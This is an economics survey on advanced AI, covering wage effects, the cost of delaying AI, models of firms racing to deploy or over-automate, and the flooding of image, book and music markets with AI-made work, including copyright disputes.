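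Some economists, including Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, think that people will keep well-paid work even if AI does everything better. In Smith's example, some computing power can provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. The same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would mean giving up $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor keeps her patients. She has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

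Tabarrok (2025) adds evidence from history in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He says workers have received 50% to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. Crafts's figures for industrial Britain agree with this, but Allen's are lower. Tabarrok also points out that population growth and better communications have brought hundreds of millions of people into competition with one another, and that less skilled workers' incomes rose even though they faced more and more people who were better than them at everything.

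Both arguments require AI labour to stay scarce enough to be expensive. Suppose chipmakers produce so much computing power that an hour with the AI doctor costs only $50, and that patients value five hours with the human doctor as much as one with the AI. Patients will then pay the human doctor at most $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and a job, but she may not be able to live on the pay. Several readers made this objection to Tabarrok. He had conceded in a later post that higher wages are not guaranteed, though he expects people to remain different enough from AI to do well.

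Smith replies that a richer society will find more uses for AI, which will keep up the price of computing power. But he accepts that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without limiting them. A shortage of chips would be such a limit, because people don't need chips to work, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because AI's owners could outbid people for both. Horses lost their place in cities when the land used for their stables became more valuable for other purposes. Smith now favours some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres can use.

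In Restrepo's model, people and AI need not specialise in different work. If AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, engineering would expand every year while medicine stood still, until the shortage of doctors made it worthwhile to use computers for medicine too. The cost of computing would then limit doctors' pay. Even so, he finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages there. This argument fails if the separate economy needs land or energy that AI firms also want.

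### Byrnes's trilemma

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, frames this disagreement as a trilemma. Economists have good evidence that labour keeps its value in the long run when the number of workers rises, because people find new uses for them. They also have good evidence that the price of a manufactured product doesn't stay high when demand rises, because factories make more of it. AI labour is both labour and a manufactured product, so it would have to be both valuable and cheap.

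Taken alone, the principle about workers implies that AI labour will remain expensive and human wages will hold up, while the principle about products implies that AI labour will become cheap and pull human wages down. Together, they imply that each new AI worker will earn far more than it costs to make, so owners will build more as fast as they can and the economy will grow faster than ever before.

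Smith and Tabarrok are closest to the first position and Epoch AI's long-run forecast to the second, while Shulman expects the third. Prices so far support the principle about products. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (Taylor, 2026) lists a study of the market for language models that found the price of their output had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Today's models can't replace most workers, however, so this doesn't show what would happen to wages if they could. The outcome Shulman expects can't last indefinitely, because growth at such a rate would soon run into limits on energy and land.

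### Who would receive the gains

Workers in the first two positions may have very different incomes even if their societies are equally rich. In the wage table, human workers earn two-thirds of all income before AI arrives and less than 7% afterwards, even when capital keeps up and their pay doesn't fall. Most of the rest goes to whoever owns the AI workers and the capital. Restrepo suggests that governments could share this income through a universal payment, or treat computing power as a public resource and distribute the returns. Jones notes that there would be far more income to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a good deal.

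Owners may not keep all the gains. The study that Taylor lists found that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, and such competition passes gains on to the firms and people who use AI, whether or not they own shares. But someone whose wage falls by half is worse off unless the prices of what he buys also fall by half, and housing prices may not fall that far because AI can't create more land to build on.

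### What a delay would cost

These growth rates give a rough estimate of what the world would lose if advanced AI arrived three years later. In an earlier draft, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than at constant growth. Between those dates the gain grows by about 0.75 percentage points a year, so a three-year delay would lower output by about 2% in a typical year. For the faster forecasts, the table assumes that growth would jump to the new rate immediately.

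| Forecast | Yearly growth with AI | Yearly growth while waiting | Output lost after a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January draft | Slightly above trend | About 2% | About 2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 13% | 2% | About 26% |
| Bayesian Investor | 30% | 2% | About 52% |
| Hanson | 45% | 4.3% | About 70% |

In the fast cases, the loss would recur every year for as long as the boom lasted. People would still reach the same income three years later, except those who died in the meantime, which is why medicine is so important to the case for abundance. About 60 million people die each year. If AI research eventually prevented one death in ten, a three-year delay would result in about 18 million more deaths.

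Jones offers a way to compare such losses with the risk of a catastrophe. American policymakers typically value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's income. A loss of 2% of output for 20 years adds up to less than half a year's income. On the bottleneck view, then, a three-year delay would be worth its cost if it cut the risk of death by half a percentage point. On the fast view, it would have to cut the risk by much more, though people who expect to become several times richer also have more to lose.

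Bottlenecks may not slow the dangers as much as the benefits. Jones points out that automating most of an economy takes a long time, but one damaged link can do great harm. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system while builders and nurses still worked much as before. That strengthens the case for waiting, if people use the time to make the technology safer.

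The estimates also assume that everyone waits. Shulman expects a country that waits alone to fall behind rivals whose economies grow to ten or a hundred times the size of its own, so it could lose far more from the same three-year delay than the world as a whole would.

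## Models of why firms deploy too much too soon, 2013 to 2026

A firm that waits alone risks falling behind, just as a country does. Economists and AI researchers have modelled how this fear can push firms to deploy AI sooner or more widely than they would if they could decide together. In most of the models, rivals risk a disaster by cutting precautions to be first. In a newer one, the technology works as intended, but firms lay off workers who are also other firms' customers.

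### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

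Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

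or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean fewer precautions, because a team's own carelessness costs it something only if it wins, and each team now wins less often.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 3, so that capability matters a good deal more than precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
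| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions. Reducing enmity between teams makes the race much safer. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk from 40% to zero.

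Extra teams make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. These assumptions fit a race to invent a revolutionary system better than they fit a hundred insurers deciding when to buy AI agents.

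### Racing for a prize that is not worth the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

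An invented example with two firms shows how this can happen. Each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If one firm races, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and if both race it is 15%. The prize is worth 15 to a firm that races alone and an average of 7.5 to each firm if both race. The table gives one firm's expected gain or loss.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −10 |
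| The firm races | +5 | −7.5 |

Each firm is better off racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect to lose 7.5 each, although both would get zero if neither raced.

If each firm had 200 to lose instead of 100, neither would race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, describes a "suicide region" in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a firm's decision, and a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how much one firm's restraint lowers the total risk. In the example, racing adds five percentage points to a risk that the firm shares, so a bigger loss gives it a reason to hold back. A firm that expects the catastrophe to be just as likely even if it holds back has no such reason.

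Researchers also disagree about the effect of adding rivals. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Together, these models support only the conclusion that one developer would be more careful than two. Whether ten are worse than three depends on how each model divides the prize and the risk.

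A limit on chips might also make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. In the 2026 model, extra computing power always brings AGI closer, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster.

### How far rivals follow a firm that slows down

According to UChicago News, in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This would also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule for everyone frees each firm from having to keep up.

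*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If only one adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

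In Gan's model, more safety research reduces risk less than slowing down does. Making every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety research, instead of 5%, would lower the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Abolishing the advantage of being first would do far more, removing by itself over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit. That share is 69% if racing carries a 25% risk. Developers could in theory abolish the advantage by publishing every advance immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

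Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition in the model to reproduce that speed. His results show how strong the incentive to win would have to be for developers to race that fast, but they are not evidence that developers will. The common limit is the best one for the three developers, but it may not be best for everybody else. Gan leaves out what customers would lose by waiting another 51 months, which is central to the abundance case.

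Firms can sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. The question became practical in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

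Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety research makes them grow by 5%. Both firms are better off keeping pace with the research if racing carries a more than 5% annual risk of disaster. But each firm also wants to get ahead of its rival, so their shared interest alone does not determine what they do. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

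Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use this knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up. AI developers watch each other for years, so the case for openness is the more realistic of the two, at least when there are few developers.

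### Deploying early or letting a rival go first

Most firms that use AI labour will never build AGI. Their choice is closer to the one in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), where a firm can deploy an AI system now or test it first. In the model, deploying the system shows everyone whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is unsafe.

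Choi and colleagues first consider a firm without rivals. It deploys at the right time if the harm to outsiders, divided by the damages the firm pays, equals the customers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. In the earlier insurance example, the customers gained 15 million and the firm 10 million, a ratio of 1.5, so the firm should pay for 160 million of the 400 million in damage and leave 240 million to others. It would then deploy exactly when society gains, which is whenever the chance of an accident is below 6.25%.

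Competition upsets this balance. If waiting also means losing 8 million in profit to a rival, the firm will accept a risk of up to 11.25%. To restore the balance, courts would have to make it pay more than if it had no rivals.

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm and give a larger share of the market to whichever deploys first. If tests are accurate, the firms learn nothing from early deployment that they would not learn from testing, and both would earn more by waiting. They may still deploy immediately to avoid losing customers. Such a race to the bottom is more likely when deploying first brings a bigger advantage and when the two systems are similar. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and deploying first matters most when both are safe, because a firm faces no competition from a rival's system that proves unsafe. In some cases neither firm would have deployed early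 if it had expected the other to wait.

Firms can also deploy too little when tests are poor. If both firms use much the same AI, each can learn whether it is safe by watching the other deploy it. Each then prefers to go second, and too few firms try it. As the risk rises, the outcome in the model changes from a race to the bottom to too little deployment, and finally to both firms waiting and being right to do so. Since many firms use copies of the same few AI models, they could deploy AI labour either too much or too little.

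Gans (2022) shows in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* that competition need not speed up adoption. His firms use AI to predict demand, so they can produce more when prices will be high and less when they will be low. As more firms do this, prices vary less and a good forecast becomes less valuable. In some circumstances, the firms without AI earn more than before. But Gans was writing before ChatGPT, about AI that helps managers decide how much labour to hire, so we can infer little from his result about agents that do the labour themselves.

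### The AI Layoff Trap

In all the race models, the pace of deployment is too fast because something might go wrong. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms would automate too much even if AI worked perfectly, because workers are also customers.

Their model has N firms that sell the same product. Each decides what share of its tasks, α, to give to AI. Suppose a worker costs 100 per task (the wage, w) and AI costs 30 (c). The firm then saves

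s = w − c = 70

on every task it automates. It starts with the easiest tasks, and each further one is harder to hand over. Fitting AI into the next task costs k × α, where k is 100 in this example. That is almost nothing for the first task and 100 for the last.

A worker who loses a task loses 100 in pay. New work or government support replaces a fraction η of it, here 30%, which leaves a loss of 70. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this industry's product, here half. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

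ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w = 35

If ten firms have equal shares of the market, the firm that automated the task bears only 3.5 of the 35 in lost demand. Its rivals bear the other 31.5, which is a demand externality.

A firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task uses up the saving minus its own lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k = (70 − 3.5) ÷ 100 = 66.5%

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

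α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35%

The difference of 31.5 percentage points is over-automation. A tax of 31.5 on each automated task (31.5% of the wage) would remove it by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose.

The same formulas give the effect on profits and pay, compared with no automation:

| | Each firm decides alone | All firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 66.5% | 35% |
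| Each firm's profit, as a share of its old wage bill | +1.2% | +6.1% |
| Workers' income | −46.6% | −24.5% |

The owners still gain from AI in this example, but they lose most of the gain by automating too much. When AI is only a little cheaper than people, they end up worse off than before. If AI cost 70% of the wage, each firm would automate 26.5% of its tasks, although the firms would do best as a group by automating none, and each would lose the equivalent of 4.8% of its old wage bill.

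A monopolist would not over-automate, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. With two firms, automation rises to 52.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect over-automation to be worst in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support. AI that produces more per task than a worker makes the problem worse, because each firm then also automates to take customers from the others, and these efforts cancel out when all firms do it.

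### Why basic income and voluntary pacts fail

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, whether or not they have lost their jobs. It raises sales for all ten firms, but a firm's sales rise by the same amount whether or not it automates one more task. Each firm still compares a saving of 70 with lost sales of 3.5, so it still automates 66.5% of its tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas value a basic income for protecting living standards, but they find that no payment, however large, would change the firms' decisions. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. It takes the same percentage of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same.

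Support that goes only to people who lose work can reduce over-automation, because it reduces the lost sales. If wage insurance and retraining replaced 65% of lost pay instead of 30%, over-automation would fall by half, to about 16 percentage points. Firms would automate 68% of tasks, slightly more than before, but the best level for all of them would rise to 52.5% because automation would do less damage.

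A pact between firms could work only if nobody cheated. If all ten agreed to stop at automating 35% of their tasks, each would gain 6.1% of its old wage bill, but a firm that secretly went back to 66.5% would gain 11.1%. If only five firms signed, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks and gain 2.1%, while the five that stayed out gained 3.6%. The other firms would not follow one firm's example, as they might in the race for AGI, because each firm's best choice is 66.5% whatever the rest do. A firm that held to 35% alone would lose 3.8%. Rivals also can't easily see how much of a firm's work AI does, or undo the automation once they find out.

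A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, so it could enforce a limit that the firms can't. It could return the revenue to the firms in equal amounts without weakening the tax, or spend it on retraining, which would shrink the externality and so the tax needed. But if only one country taxed automation, the work might move abroad. And if AI became so cheap and easy to install that full automation was best even for the firms collectively, there would be no excess automation for the tax to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then fund a basic income with a tax on profits.

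### Where the lost spending goes

These results depend on several simplifications, including the assumption that wages stay the same however many people lose work. If wages fall, workers become cheaper and firms have less reason to replace them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms in which full automation would halve the wage. The firms automate 44% of tasks, although 26% would be best for them collectively. With fixed wages, they would automate 65%, and 35% would be best. Falling wages therefore reduce the over-automation by about two-fifths, but everyone who still has a job earns less.

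The model also simplifies by assuming that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spent half, and fitting AI into the work cost nothing, their spending would exactly replace the lost sales in this example. With k equal to the wage, owners' spending reduces automation only from 66.5% to 63.6%. The money firms spend on installing AI lowers profits and, in the model, does not return to the industry as sales.

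The model also leaves out a benefit to customers. Its firms produce the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so the price falls when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the lower price as a loss to the firms but not as a gain to buyers. Even at 66.5%, each automated task costs less than a worker would. Whether society loses therefore depends largely on whether the people who lost those tasks find something else worth doing.

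The most serious difficulty is that the model has only one industry. Money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who save more of it. In an economy that adjusts smoothly, more saving lowers interest rates, and cheaper borrowing raises other spending until it makes up for what workers no longer spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that there would then be no case for their tax. They think the externality is real if interest rates are already too close to zero to fall much, or if people who lose their jobs can't borrow against future pay. The model is therefore better as a warning about mass layoffs during a slump than as a description of normal times. Its distinctive prediction is that profits will fall while firms lay off large numbers of people, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show.

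A more dramatic version of the argument spread in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a fictional account of a crisis in 2028 (described in Albrecht 2026, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*). In the scenario, AI takes over office work, people who lose their jobs spend less, and firms respond by buying more AI and dismissing more staff, a spiral that Citrini says has "no natural brake". Companies fail, people default on their mortgages and unemployment reaches 10%.

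Albrecht, an economist, replies that lower prices would slow the process the scenario describes. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it and have money left over for other things. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. He also objects to the scenario's idea of output that never circulates through the economy, because all output is income to somebody. If workers' share of income falls from 56% to 46%, owners receive the difference and spend or invest it. In the scenario itself, technology companies invest hundreds of billions in data centres.

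Albrecht's argument works well against an unstoppable collapse, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Output also equals income in a recession, when both fall. He accepts that downward spirals sometimes happen but says Citrini gives no specific reason to expect one. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough, that would be one. Demand for a cheaper service doesn't always grow as it did for bank branches, and where it does, AI may do much of the extra work.

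Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare their model with one by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in which firms automate too much for a different reason. People who lose their jobs may need to borrow while they move to new work, but lenders may refuse them, and firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. The problem would exist even with only one firm, so it does not depend on competition or lost sales. It is a reason to slow automation for the workers' sake, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim that firms would profit from slowing down. The hardship is also more plausible, because it requires only that some people who lose their jobs can't get a loan.

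### Handing decisions to AI

Firms compete on how fast and cheaply they make decisions, as well as on what they produce. A bank that has a person approve every loan is slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so each bank leaves a few more decisions to AI. Governments that compete with other governments may do the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their own institutions in this way, without any AI system seizing power.

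According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, a government will lose less by neglecting its citizens, and strikes and protests will have less force. People would then find it hard to regain their influence, because they would have little to bargain with.

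Human oversight may also become harder to pay for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that getting people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A clerk who finds one mistake in ten thousand decisions has little reason to keep looking carefully, and her employer has little reason to keep paying for checks that almost never change anything, even if the rare mistake is very costly.

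One reply is that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Shareholders already leave almost all decisions to managers, and an AI system that followed instructions faithfully might serve them better than managers with their own ambitions. Citizens could also use AI to monitor their government and notice early if it stops listening to them. But this argument depends on AI systems reliably doing what their users want. It is also more reassuring for people who own shares than for those whose only bargaining power is their work.

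Another reply is that the law can keep people in charge of particular decisions. If every bank must have a person review the loan applications it refuses, no bank loses customers to a rival because of the review. This is the common rule from the race models, and it likewise doesn't bind competitors in other countries. It also achieves little if the reviewer approves whatever the AI recommends.

The argument's first step, that competition rewards firms for taking people out of routine decisions, follows from the same incentives as the race models. The claim that people could not later reverse this is much harder to test, because today's governments and firms still depend on human workers, taxpayers and customers.

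## Markets flooded with AI-made goods, 2022 to 2026

Models of over-automation and deployment races are hard to test because most firms have not yet handed their main work to AI, but market flooding is easier to observe. Since 2022, image generators and language models have cut the cost of making a passable picture, book or song to almost nothing, and people upload them in bulk.

### What becomes scarce

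Suppose readers spend 1 million a year on gardening guides and all guides sell equally well. If a guide costs 1,000 to produce, people keep publishing them until there are 1,000, each earning just enough to cover its cost. If AI cuts the cost to 10, the number rises to 100,000 and each guide earns 10. Anyone who still needs to earn 1,000 per guide has to stop publishing. A bookseller who spends ten minutes checking each guide needs about 170 hours in the first case and 17,000 in the second. Readers have 100 times as many guides to choose from and no more time to choose.

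Real guides don't sell equally well, and some of the new ones may be better than anything already on sale. When an author loses readers to a better guide, that is fair competition, and the readers gain. But crowding is an externality, because each extra guide makes all the others slightly harder to find and its publisher pays nothing for that. Fraudsters who can fake demand can collect money without having any readers. When someone has to check every submission by hand, worthless ones take up time that good ones need.

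When supply surges, falling prices can lead customers to buy some of the extra work. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where customers commission art. After a generator of anime-style images leaked, prices for such images fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%. But many platforms charge one price for everything, or charge nothing, so extra supply there mainly makes each work less likely to be found.

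### A picture library that let AI in

One of the largest platforms supplying stock images to businesses and journalists began accepting AI-made images in December 2022, but required sellers to label them. It kept AI out of some markets, mainly because of legal worries about pictures that contain brand names. Buyers pay a subscription and every image costs the same, so sellers cannot compete on price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared the markets that opened to AI with those that stayed closed. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gave newer estimates for the same rule change.

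| Change after AI images arrived | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Quality of images | +2% | +10% |

The two sets of estimates differ in the size of each change but not in its direction. In the newer set, artists working without AI produced 15% fewer images and their sales fell by 28%. AI images therefore took customers from human artists as well as attracting new ones. The artists who remained moved into less crowded niches. The average quality of human-made images also rose slightly, probably because weaker artists had left.

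Buyers paid no less per image, so they gained from a better selection. The 2025 paper estimates that variety increased by 28% to 35%. It also found signs of crowding, since any given image became less likely to sell, and the quality of images sold rose much less in large markets than in small ones. The newer work finds that AI images closely resemble one another, which may limit their value. Goldberg and Lam do not calculate whether the buyers' gains outweighed the artists' losses.

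Competition from AI hurt artists less in the market for pictures of people. Sellers of such pictures need a signed release from the person shown, which may be harder to arrange for an AI-generated face. The platform's staff also reviewed every submission and rejected redundant or poor ones, so a site that accepts everything might do worse.

### Illustrators and authors

On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, anyone can view illustrations for free, so artists compete first for attention and then for money. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied how the site changed after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. A month later, AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same across panels. The study could therefore use comic artists as a comparison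 group.

Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv took up AI as a main tool. Among the rest, illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works than they would have without the launch, and those who linked to paid work posted 14.3% fewer. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Both declines were larger for artists who drew subjects that AI users had posted about heavily, such as Pokémon. This could reflect crowding, or viewers preferring the AI pictures.

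Book authors seem to have fared better. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 titles. It found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but flagged 30% of those from 2023 and more than 60% during 2025. The AI books had fewer readers and lower star ratings. Authors who had published before language models spread released more books than before, and the number and quality of books without AI stayed stable.

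Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they did pay) by about 7% in 2025. In the simplest version of their model, each reader's benefit is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ is the appeal of a book and Σ means adding up over all the books on sale. Every extra book increases the total, however dull it is, and the formula subtracts nothing for the time readers spend sorting. The estimate therefore can't show harm from crowding. Even so, 7% is a small return on nearly three times as many books, and the latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain only modest.

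### Uploads and listening on Deezer

The gap between what people upload and what others want is widest in music. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, up from about 10,000 a day early in 2025. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of all uploads. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The fraud rate across the whole catalogue was 8%, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the rate for AI tracks is still 85%, genuine plays of AI music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

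Fraud is profitable because streaming services divide a shared pool of royalties according to how often songs are played. Bots that play one song millions of times are easy to spot, but a fraudster with hundreds of thousands of AI songs can spread the plays so thinly that no single song stands out. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with AI songs and bots. Deezer believes that most AI uploads are meant for fraud, but the share of fraudulent plays can't prove that, because a few people with bots can generate more plays than thousands of amateurs.

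Deezer attributes AI music's low share of streams to its policy of leaving the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. New songs of any kind also compete with decades of older recordings, so the low share doesn't mean that listeners dislike AI music. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people could not tell which was which. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of users have AI tracks in their playlists, although 74% think they have none.

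Upload counts are a poor guide to what musicians lose. Deezer pays nothing for the fraudulent streams it finds, so the damage on Deezer is probably small. A service that can't recognise the fraud would pay the fraudsters out of other musicians' royalties. Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in a thousand, but its researchers have acknowledged that the detector recognised music from only certain generators and that people could get round it (Michigan Public, 2025).

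### Market dilution in court

AI developers train models on copyrighted books, pictures and songs, often without permission. In the United States they defend this as fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two judges in the same California district disagreed about whether a flood of competing works counts as harm to that market.

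In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that training a language model on books was fair use. According to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he compared the model to an aspiring writer who reads many books for inspiration. He refused to count "an explosion of competing works" as harm. On this view, copyright protects authors against copying but not against competition from rivals who learned by reading their books.

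Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He argued that teaching a child to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books. An AI-written romance can take a sale from a human-written one even if it copies none of its sentences. Chhabria called this harm market dilution. He thought it would have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected authors to win many future cases with this argument.

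The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* still lost. They had focused on two other claims, that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. No expert got Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books. Chhabria also ruled that authors can't count lost fees for the disputed use as harm, because that would assume they were entitled to them. The authors offered almost no evidence of dilution, and Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after Llama 3 came out.

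Even good sales figures might not prove that training on copyrighted work caused the harm. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, not a world without AI. A model trained only on old books might flood the market too. The 28% fall in sales of human-made stock images is the kind of harm he described, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from training on copyrighted pictures. The evidence on books helps developers, since established authors are publishing more, although their earnings may have fallen. Lawfare adds that new media have often enlarged the market for older works. On the stock-image platform, however, human artists sold less even though the market grew.

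Later cases have not settled the question. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the authors in *Bartz*, about $3,000 per book, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that the settlement was for downloading pirated copies. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The tool could only find existing text, so Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the ruling leaves open whether a flood of new works counts as harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the court did count lost licence fees, which both California judges had refused to do. If other courts extend that reasoning to generative AI, authors might win without proving dilution.

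Music publishers are making the dilution argument against Anthropic over song lyrics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports their claim that people asked Claude for new lyrics nearly 120,000 times in six months. Anthropic replied that the publishers could not name a single instance of harm to their market. Judge Eumi Lee questioned the publishers' theory at a hearing on 21 October 2026 but did not rule. *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at another hearing nine days later.

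If authors won, developers would probably pay for licences, since Chhabria expected them to find a way to pay. Licences would compensate authors, but would reduce the number of AI-written books only if they made the books noticeably more expensive to produce.

### Reviewers who could not keep up

The maintainers of Curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. An AI can write a convincing report in seconds, but an expert has to study the code to refute it. The maintainers ended the payments after fewer than 5% of reports turned out to describe real flaws.

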